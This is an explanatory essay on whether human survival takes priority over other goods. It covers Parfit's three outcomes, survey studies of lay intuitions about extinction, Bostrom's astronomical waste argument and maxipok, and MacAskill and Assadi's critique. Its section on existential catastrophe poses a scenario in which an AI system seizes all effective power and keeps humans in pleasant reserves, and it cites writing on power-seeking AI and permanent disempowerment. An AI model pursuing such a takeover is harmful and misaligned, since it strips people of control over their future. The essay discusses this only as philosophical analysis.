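# Does human survival come before every other good? The premise and its role in judging risky technology

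## What does it mean to put human survival first?

Human extinction is the end of the human species, whether or not it leaves successors. Natural threats are unlikely to cause it soon. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, cites an estimate that threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. The estimate is based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. The dangers that people create, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence, are newer, and their probability is much harder to estimate.

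Arguments over such technologies usually depend on some view of how bad extinction would be compared with the loss of other things people care about, such as health, knowledge, freedom and justice. Often that view is the survival premise, the claim that the survival of humanity takes priority over other goods. Some versions of the premise are much stronger than others. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes an open letter of 2023 in which many leading technologists called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay from a research centre at Elon University, goes much further. It calls for an international ban on building more powerful AI, on the ground that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Whether survival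 is one priority among several or an overriding one affects what people should do.

### Three readings of the premise

The weakest reading gives survival heavy weight, but enough of some other good can still outweigh it. The American judge Richard Posner was in effect using this reading in 2004 when he put the cost of human extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion, a figure that Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, quotes in a paper on population ethics. At that figure, a 1% chance of extinction has an expected cost of $6 trillion, so a technology that carries this risk but brings $7 trillion in benefits is worth it.

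If survival has absolute priority, any reduction in the chance of extinction, however small, outweighs any amount of other goods. Philosophers call this "lexical priority", after the dictionary, which lists every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Other goods still matter on this reading, but only for choosing between options with the same chance of extinction.

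The prohibition on gambling is a rule about conduct. It forbids anyone to stake humanity's existence, whatever the odds or the gain. Many readers know this position from the philosopher Hans Jonas. It resembles the rule that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others. A surgeon who accepts that rule can agree that five survivors are better than one and still refuse to operate.

### Two cases that pull the readings apart

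In Case A, a technology would raise the value of the whole future by 5% but has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and humanity faces no other dangers. If the future without the technology has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, building the technology has an expected value of 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, compared with 1 for not building it.

Someone who gives survival heavy weight can accept or refuse that trade, depending on how much worse she thinks extinction is than the loss of the future alone. If she counts that extra evil as *w*, her sum is 1.04 − 0.01*w*, which drops below 1 once *w* is greater than about 4. Two people who both give survival heavy weight can therefore disagree about Case A. A believer in absolute priority must refuse, because the chance of extinction rises from zero to 1%. Anyone who accepts the prohibition must also refuse, because building the technology is a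 gamble with humanity's existence.

In Case B the same technology also removes a 2% chance of extinction from another source, perhaps a pandemic that it would allow doctors to stop. Building it therefore lowers total risk from 2% to 1%. Absolute priority requires people to build it, even if doing so would make everyone poorer. Heavy weight gives the same answer, since building scores 1.04 and not building scores 0.98, and a larger *w* widens the gap. The prohibition still rules it out, because whoever builds the technology takes a 1% risk of human extinction.

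| | Case A: adds a 1% risk | Case B: adds a 1% risk, removes a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight | May build | Should build |
| Absolute priority | Must refuse | Must build |
| Prohibition on gambling | Must refuse | Must refuse |

Case B is a problem for defenders of the prohibition. By refusing, they leave humanity in twice the danger, so they need to explain why creating a risk is so much worse than leaving a larger one in place. They could revise the rule so that an act counts as a gamble only if it raises the total risk. But then the rule leads to the same conclusions as absolute priority in both cases, and it is no longer clear how the two positions differ.

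Someone who gives survival absolute priority has to compare the chances of extinction first, and consider everything else only where those chances are equal. Modelling this priority as an infinite penalty for extinction doesn't work, because one per cent of an infinite loss is as large as two per cent of it, so the calculation could not favour the safer option in Case B.

### Value and risk

The sum in Case A is an expected value, which is the total you get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Several other ideas from moral philosophy also come up often in this debate.

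Philosophers use "the greater good" to mean the outcome that is better overall, from no particular person's point of view. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, uses "the good" in this sense and distinguishes it from what people ought to do. He does not assume that only the goodness of outcomes bears on right action. The prohibition on gambling depends on this distinction, because if people always had to bring about the better outcome, nobody could defend a refusal in Case B.

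A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and not for what it brings about. This definition comes from the philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns (2024) discusses at length in *'Humanity'*. The distinction exposes a weakness in the argument that everything else is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Survival is certainly a precondition of all other human goods, but a driver's survival is also a precondition of everything else in her life, and she still takes the risk of driving to see her friends. If survival matters because of the goods it makes possible, then a slightly lower chance of having those goods can be worth accepting in exchange for more of them. This reasoning gives survival heavy weight, but absolute priority requires the further claim that survival also matters in a way that no quantity of those goods could match. The 2026 essay may not be meant to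 go that far, since it also objects that lesser measures would not bring the risk down "to an acceptable level", which suggests that some level would be acceptable.

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the total lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, so extra happy lives add value (Greaves 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). A person-affecting view counts only the welfare of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose, and on this view someone who is never conceived loses nothing.

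The choice between these two views can matter more than anything in Case A as it stands. In that case, the 5% gain is assumed to cover the whole future, so the gain and the possible loss both grow with the size of the future, and the size cancels out. Suppose instead that the technology benefits only people now alive, and that the future as a whole is worth 1,000 times as much as their lives. If their lives are worth 1 in total, a 5% gain to them is worth 0.05, while a 1% chance of losing the whole future is an expected loss of about 10, or 200 times as much. On a person-affecting view, the expected loss is only 0.01, because only the living have anything to lose, and the technology looks worth the risk again.

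Someone who holds the total view and gives survival heavy weight can end up giving much the same advice as someone who gives it absolute priority, because the future is so large. Calculations based on the size of the future also give Nick Bostrom's maxipok its appeal. Under this rule of thumb, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

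### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known test of how bad extinction is comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. He supposed that most people would pick the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between that war and the death of everyone was "very much greater".

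The comparison tests whether extinction is bad because of the deaths or because of the loss of all that would have come afterwards. If only deaths counted, the step from peace would be 99 times as bad as the last step. Parfit's answer depends on how much time is left. He reckons that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second.

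He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Others see little value in such a sum but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the loss of the highest achievements in these areas, which would have come in future centuries. Someone with a strictly person-affecting view has reason to disagree with both groups, because on that view the step from killing 99% of people to killing everyone adds only the deaths of the remaining 1%.

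Parfit's comparison doesn't involve trading a risk of extinction against another good, so agreeing with him doesn't commit anyone to giving survival absolute priority. Rendall cites an estimate that a war that kills everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one that kills 99%. Even a person who accepts that ratio should run a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction to prevent a war certain to kill 99%. Someone who gives survival absolute priority could not take that chance if no other risk of extinction were involved.

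The comparison also assumes that the surviving 1% recover. If they never rebuild, most of what Parfit wanted to save is already lost in the war that kills 99%, and the difference between that war and one that kills everyone is smaller. His worst outcome also looks doubtful as a forecast. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, even though he cites a model in which more than five billion people die after a war between Russia and the United States. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

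### Whose survival, and until when?

On the simplest view, human survival means the survival of the biological species, *Homo sapiens*, so humanity ends when its last member dies. Finneron-Burns thinks few people really hold this view when pressed, and she offers three cases to show why.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. The species survives in all three, but she suspects most people would say that humanity was over, or at least that whatever they wanted to protect had gone. Frick has a gentler example, in which the species survives but its civilisation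 doesn't, because each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed.

If civilisation is what matters, though, *Homo sapiens* may be dispensable. Machines could in principle reason, make discoveries and build a culture. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, uses the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Under definitions this wide, the survival of worthy artificial successors would count as the survival of humanity.

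Finneron-Burns resists this by defining humanity as human bodies *with* reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and also if machines replace people, however well the machines live. She admits that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain why bodies matter, and she takes her explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos who does the thinking and the composing, but it can matter *to us* that humans do. That seems a fair account of why people care, but it is less clear whether it would give an impartial judge any reason to care. Her definition also seems to imply, oddly, that if the people in Hell on Earth overthrew their government after a century and ended their misery, humanity would have gone extinct and come back.

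Mogensen is more relaxed about the definition, because he thinks it should follow from the reason for caring about survival. People who want to conserve something valuable that already exists will look for descendants similar to present human beings in mind and body, and exclude those who have become radically alien. Others, who care mainly about which values will govern the future, can accept very strange descendants if they became strange for good reasons. He imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, copied long ago from human brains, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. That future seems too different from a dead planet to belong in the same category.

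He adds that the choice of definition matters less over short periods, because the end of humanity in any of these senses would then probably coincide with the end of *Homo sapiens*. This reasoning depends on digital minds not arriving soon.

A separate problem is which time period to consider. Greaves points out that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe to worry about is *premature* extinction. This causes more trouble for giving survival absolute priority than for giving it heavy weight. If extinction at some time is certain, no act can reduce its chance, so a rule to minimise that chance can't guide decisions unless it includes a deadline. The choice of deadline can then determine which acts the rule favours. A technology might make extinction less likely before 2100 but more likely before 2500,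 and the idea of putting survival first doesn't settle which date to use.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Suppose that an AI system gains all effective power on Earth and keeps a few million humans alive in pleasant reserves. It feeds them, treats their illnesses and encourages them to breed, much as people do with giant pandas, but they will never again decide anything important. Humans have not gone extinct in this scenario, but by most accounts something about as bad has happened.

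The usual term for the wider class of disasters is existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves gives examples that don't involve AI taking over. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential catastrophe into biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and insists that avoiding it means avoiding all three. The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and may be much higher. Public discussion blurs the distinction between the two. AI researchers use "P(doom)" as shorthand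 for the chance that AI brings about a catastrophe, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote a figure mean literal extinction while others include collapse or the loss of control over society.

People disagree about how likely the panda outcome is compared with extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the possibility in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, and that most scenarios in which it didn't would still be catastrophically bad for humanity.

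Some people would not put every such outcome in the same class as extinction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith includes the premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but he grants that someone could question it. One reason for doubt is that Ord defines "humanity" widely. If the AI systems in charge are moral agents with good lives, "humanity" in his sense might still be realising its potential while the biological humans live in their reserves.

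The panda case is a serious problem for absolute priority if "survival" means only that the species continues to exist. Suppose a free humanity faces a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, and the AI keepers could reduce it to zero. Absolute priority would then require people to hand themselves over to the keepers. Hardly anyone who says survival comes first can want that, so the natural fix is to give priority to avoiding existential catastrophe instead of extinction.

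The repair brings a value judgment into the premise. People could check survival in the plain sense by counting the living, but whether something is an existential catastrophe depends partly on how bad it is. Greaves in effect defines the term this way when, for simplicity, she counts any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Putting survival first then means giving priority to avoiding the loss of nearly everything valuable. Few people would object to that, and much of the disagreement moves to which futures involve such a loss. The panda reserve is a fairly easy case, but a populous world in which people live well and machines make every important decision is much harder to judge.

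## Do people in fact judge extinction to be uniquely bad?

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about how much worse it is for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die. Later writers often assume more agreement. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk and impatience, states that extinction "should intuitively imply a greater loss than the combined loss of all lives", because human history and a potentially glorious future would also be lost. Mogensen writes that many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths of billions. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, a philosophy article, starts from the weaker claim that "many of us" think extinction would be very bad. Finneron-Burns wonders whether philosophers neglected the subject for so long because most people find it obvious that extinction would be bad, though she admits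 she can't be sure.

Psychologists can test such claims if they distinguish three beliefs. The first is that extinction would be bad simply because it would kill about eight billion people. The second is that it would be worse than those deaths alone, because something else of value would end with them. The third is that survival matters more than other goods, such as health, education and justice. Only the third is the survival premise, and the evidence that people hold it is by far the weakest of the three.

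### Most people think extinction is bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Respondents also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (average 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that they had a moral obligation to do so (5.7).

The majority is smaller when people have a middle option. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) let people answer "neither good nor bad" in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In two American samples (185 and 251 people) and one Chinese sample (143 people), 66% to 70% said extinction would be bad, 21% to 27% chose the middle option, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good.

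When Coleman and colleagues offered a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, people gave most support to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still thought a painless one was bad. This suggests that people object to more than the suffering, but it doesn't show that they object to anything beyond the deaths, because a painless catastrophe could still kill everyone.

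Both studies relied heavily on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and neither is a national poll. Lucius Caviola worked on both. In *The End of the World*, the research institute ORI describes a project that began in May 2025 and includes nationally representative surveys and experiments on the subject. No results from the project appear to be public yet.

### Parfit's comparison, put to the public

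Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's three outcomes to test whether people think extinction is bad beyond the deaths it involves. Participants read about a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that immediately kills 100%. The researchers dropped Parfit's word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, left the cause of the deaths open, and lowered his 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

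Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second.

The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions. In the plain version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking. As Parfit had predicted, only a minority of those 213 found extinction uniquely bad (50 people, or 23%).

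The other versions each changed the story:

- In one, the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In another, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children.
- A third kept the human deaths and added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. It said that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
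- The last promised a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. If 80% died, humanity would first recover to its original size. If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

The team then tested all five versions on 855 Americans, and the plain and utopian versions on 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited this group through the Effective Altruism newsletter and social media groups.

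| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility, no deaths | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term consequences stressed | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future promised | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

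Among the public and the students, every increase over the plain version was statistically significant except the increase for sterility among Americans, which fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.059).

The percentages exclude everyone who didn't give the expected ranking, including a third of the Oxford students in the plain version. Counting these people lowers the figures, but the share still rises from 19% in the plain version to 67% in the utopian one among the British participants, and from 24% to 65% among the students. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the comparison, and Coleman and colleagues asked different questions.

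The plain result shows that most people, without prompting, don't put an enormous value on what extinction destroys besides the living, but it doesn't show that they put no value on it. If every death counts equally, going from no catastrophe to 80% dead is, in deaths alone, four times as bad as going from 80% to 100%. Anyone who calls the final 20% the greater difference must therefore think that whatever else disappears with the last people is worse than the deaths of a further 60% of humanity, or roughly five billion people. Someone who thinks the lost future is as bad as three billion deaths believes that extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, but she would still answer with the majority.

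### Why the answers move

Schubert and colleagues think people give the default answer partly because they feel strongly for the victims. Judged by its victims alone, a catastrophe that kills 80% already does most of the harm that extinction would. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, this feeling is weaker and more people notice the extinction itself.

The zebra result may also have arisen because people are used to hearing about wild animals as species that need conserving, and many may care about zebras as a species much more than about any particular zebra. The sterility version is a cleaner test, because the victims are still human and the only change is that nobody is killed. It doubled the share of people in Britain who judged extinction uniquely bad, but its effect in the United States was small and uncertain.

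The researchers also think people overlook the long-term consequences, since a short reminder raised the share of British participants who judged extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%. But the reminder also added new information. In the plain version, participants had to decide for themselves whether the surviving 20% would rebuild, which Parfit's comparison takes for granted, so some of the shift may come from learning that recovery was possible. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and six in ten of the Americans did not judge extinction uniquely bad, so forgetting about the future can't be the whole explanation.

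The utopian version had the largest effect, and it changed the facts of the case by describing a better future than most people expect. The 183 Americans in the earlier survey thought that if humanity survived, the future would be about as good as the present (their average rating was 4.5, where 4 meant "about as good"). The better they expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction (a correlation of 0.51). So someone could consistently give opposite answers to the plain and utopian versions if she doubts that the future will be that good.

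The evidence fits less well with the explanation that the public gives no weight to people who would never be born, as on a person-affecting view. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that participants saw creating new happy people as good rather than neutral, and that prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with more total welfare. The Americans in the 2019 survey were more lukewarm. Their answers averaged 4.5 out of 7, just above the midpoint, on whether a happy person's coming into existence makes the world better.

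Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder. In both general-public samples, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The link was modest, though, and skill at puzzles is weak evidence of good judgement about extinction. The researchers also suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may motivate people to work on preventing it. But getting involved in that work could just as well lead them to that view, because people in those social media groups have probably met Parfit's argument already.

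### Ranking survival against other goods

Some answers appear to support the survival premise. The 183 Americans in the 2019 survey leaned towards saying that work on extinction risk deserved funding more than other areas of government such as education, health care and social security (5.4 out of 7). In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, 63% agreed that reducing the risks of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought 11% of global income should go towards reducing these risks, compared with the 2% they believed was being spent.

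The results changed when the researchers asked people to compare extinction directly with other issues. In March 2024 they asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. But people disagreed sharply about extinction. Its ranks varied more than those of any other issue, and more than if they had been spread evenly from first to eighth, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

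Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Someone who gives survival absolute priority should name a figure close to zero, so the typical respondent is far from holding that view.

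Of the Americans who answered this question, 71% set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that preventing extinction should not currently be the top priority. But 63% of the same sample had agreed that it should be, so at least a third of the sample must have given both answers. Many people who agreed with the phrase "very highest priority" probably meant only that preventing extinction matters a great deal.

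The thresholds fell when people first considered a smaller disaster. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be before it became the top priority. They then set a median threshold of 9.5% for human extinction, compared with 20% among those who hadn't considered the city. Considering the city first barely changed people's willingness to put resources into extinction prevention instead of healthcare, education, law and order, transportation or homelessness.

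An experiment with another 568 Americans gave some of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice problems. The training didn't change their priorities either. But it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

The untreated groups in these two experiments leaned in opposite directions. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over the five other issues, they averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, run two months later. One possible reason is that everyone in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill the whole world's population if it happened. If a little context can reverse the average preference, neither figure is a firm measure of what the public values.

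The low ranking is also hard to explain by saying that people care only about those now alive. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, a huge number even if the future counts for nothing. People may not do this sum, or may not quite believe their own estimates. They may also doubt that anyone can identify measures that would work, although 92% of one American sample said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are relatively fixed and depend little on their stated beliefs about likelihood. The ranking is good evidence that most people don't already hold the survival premise, but it doesn't show that they have considered and rejected it.

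### What philosophers think

There is much less evidence about philosophers. In July 2021, *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, announced a survey by Émile Torres, then at Leibniz Universität Hannover, and Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee. Their anonymous questionnaire had about 50 questions and was open to students and professors. It covered whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral, whether causing or allowing it would be wrong, and whether it would matter if a new species of humans replaced us or if everyone chose extinction.

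No published results appear to exist. Torres's own publication list, which includes work due out in 2026, has no paper reporting them.

The results might have been hard to interpret anyway. One commenter on Daily Nous noted that "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be better than nothing or better than a world with people in it. Another complained that many questions required predictions nobody could make, and chose "neither agree nor disagree" for perhaps most of them. He thought only someone who gave humanity's existence lexical priority over everything else could say with confidence whether the world would be better without humans. He found that view "absurdly preposterous", so he preferred to assume that people who claimed to hold it were lying or speaking loosely.

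## Do the lives of future people make survival outweigh everything else?

The best-known argument for putting survival first depends on how many people might live if humanity survives. It has five premises:

1. A happy life makes the world better, whoever lives it and whenever they live. (People who hold a person-affecting view deny this.)
2. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today.
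3. Extinction would prevent all of those lives.
4. A chance of some outcome is worth the value of that outcome multiplied by its probability.
5. People alive today can change the probability of extinction.

If all five are true, a tiny cut in the chance of extinction can be worth more than an enormous benefit to people alive now. Parfit's comparison of the three outcomes already relied on the second and third premises, since he thought most of what extinction would destroy lay in the billion years ahead. But he stipulated the results of the catastrophes he compared, so he didn't need probabilities. Nick Bostrom added probabilities and very large numbers to the argument.

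### A percentage point of risk against ten million years

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling it.

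His higher estimate assumes that computers could run simulated human minds. He supposes that a star could power 10⁴² computing operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. On those figures, a century's delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, and a second's delay about 10²⁹ fewer.

Bostrom takes this as a reason to put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of that time, and a 1% chance of never reaching them would waste the same amount on average. This is why he claims that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Realistic delays would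 last years or decades. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million.

Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thinks many other people should agree. His argument also applies to someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, provided they think that it is always better for more people to enjoy these things and that distance in time doesn't make them matter less. Even these conditions can be relaxed slightly, because the number of possible future people is so large.

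Bostrom accepts that the calculation changes on a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, existing people would lose an average of perhaps 40 years each in a sudden extinction. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't outweigh everything else. If some living people might survive long enough to share in that future, they need technology to arrive quickly as well as safely, and they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom revisited that balance for AI in a 2026 paper.

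Maxipok follows from the total view if the future has only two possible values. Suppose an existential catastrophe leaves a future worth 0 and every other future is worth the same large amount, *V*. If *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, the expected value of the future is *P* × *V*. Nobody can change *V*, so the only way to increase the expected value is to raise *P*, which is the aim of maxipok. If people can also change *V*, following maxipok may lead to bad decisions.

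### Saving the world and making it worse

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi test maxipok against such a case in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagine that small terrorist groups have become able to build biological weapons that could kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to zero. But this government would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

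If the future without a world government is worth 1, refusing to form one has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Forming one guarantees survival, but the future is then worth only 0.95. Maxipok still requires forming one, because under that rule only the chance of catastrophe matters.

MacAskill and Assadi have a general way to separate the two effects. They compare an action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money she controls. *P*₀ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and *K*₀ is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the same quantities if she acts. Counting a catastrophe as worth 0, the action changes expected value by

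(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

They call the first term the action's existential impact, which is the value of changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which is the value of changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so it makes things worse by 0.04 overall. It would be worth forming only if it removed a risk greater than 5%, or reduced the future's value by less than 1%.

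The example is roughly the reverse of Case A, in which a technology added 5% to the value of the future and a 1% risk of extinction. As in that case, the answer can change for someone who thinks extinction is an extra evil on top of the lost future. She should prefer the world government if she counts that extra evil as more than 4 times the value of the whole future. But she needs a reason other than the number of future lives, because the calculation has already counted them.

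### Are futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Maxipok would still be good advice if lasting losses of 5% never happened. MacAskill and Assadi think its defenders must assume that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can produce a future in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy, and they consider three reasons for believing it and reject them all.

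One view is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become a nearly ideal one. Bostrom has suggested something like this, and MacAskill and Assadi compare it to gravity. An object passing a planet either escapes or is pulled in, and a society that achieves even 1% of what is possible might likewise be drawn on to 90%. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed his mind.

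A more sophisticated version of this defence starts from the fact that people get tired of luxuries. Someone who owns a galaxy has little use for more personal comfort, so even a weak wish to do good might lead her to use nearly all of it for that purpose. MacAskill and Assadi reply that other wishes are just as hard to satisfy. Some people might want to collect star systems or build endless temples to their god. And people who sincerely want to do good don't always know what is good.

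Another reason to believe Dichotomy is that value might have a ceiling so low that most surviving civilisations would get near it. MacAskill and Assadi find this idea intuitive. They imagine a hundred billion people living in freedom and great happiness, with war over and nature restored. They can't think of any future so good that they would trade this one for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of that better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

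However, the ceiling has to be low enough that many futures would come close to it, but far enough above the present world that survival could still add much more value.

Bad futures raise a worse problem, because badness appears to have no matching limit. A world of excruciating suffering seems to get about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many victims. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If one solar system's worth of happiness comes close to the limit on goodness, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Then even a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst future makes survival bad on balance. MacAskill and Assadi note that promoting human extinction might then be one of the best things to do, even though the argument was meant to defend maxipok.

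The remaining defence depends on the assumption that the best use of matter and energy is at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. On that assumption, a civilisation that found and devoted itself to this use would have an enormously good future, and any other would achieve almost nothing by comparison. There is a little evidence that experiences vary this much. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic attacks.

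On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that most people would swap ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by years of nothing much. They remain undecided, which seems right because nobody knows what the best possible experience would be like.

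Their more persuasive objection applies even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. Different groups might settle different parts of space, and some might use their share well while others waste it. If a third of the stars went to groups that used them well, the future would have about a third of its possible value. Someone who could slightly increase that share would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. They add that anyone unsure whether the values of possible futures cluster around two points should expect a spread of values, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a smoother one fills in the middle.

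A further defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. Empires fall, and perhaps the world government would too. But MacAskill and Assadi think it is at least as likely as extinction that some values, institutions or distribution of power will become permanent this century. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves exactly and check later versions against stored originals. Settled star systems may also be easy to defend, in which case whoever arrives first could keep them.

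They point out that even if the effects of everything else did fade over time, the result would be a different rule from maxipok. People would try to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives, and a takeover by AI might not reduce that chance, even if every human died.

### Is maxipok only a rule of thumb?

MacAskill and Assadi summarised their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in *Against Maxipok* (2026). Several readers objected, including Owen Cotton-Barratt (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He thinks it is a mistake to call maxipok false, because it is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might use. Bostrom had called it "a rule of thumb" at best.

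Cotton-Barratt also thinks MacAskill and Assadi's version of Dichotomy is too strong. He finds a weaker version more plausible, in which most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures would lose more than 90% of those futures' value. Such arrangements would count as existential catastrophes, so a person following maxipok would try to prevent them anyway. He accepts that there would be exceptions.

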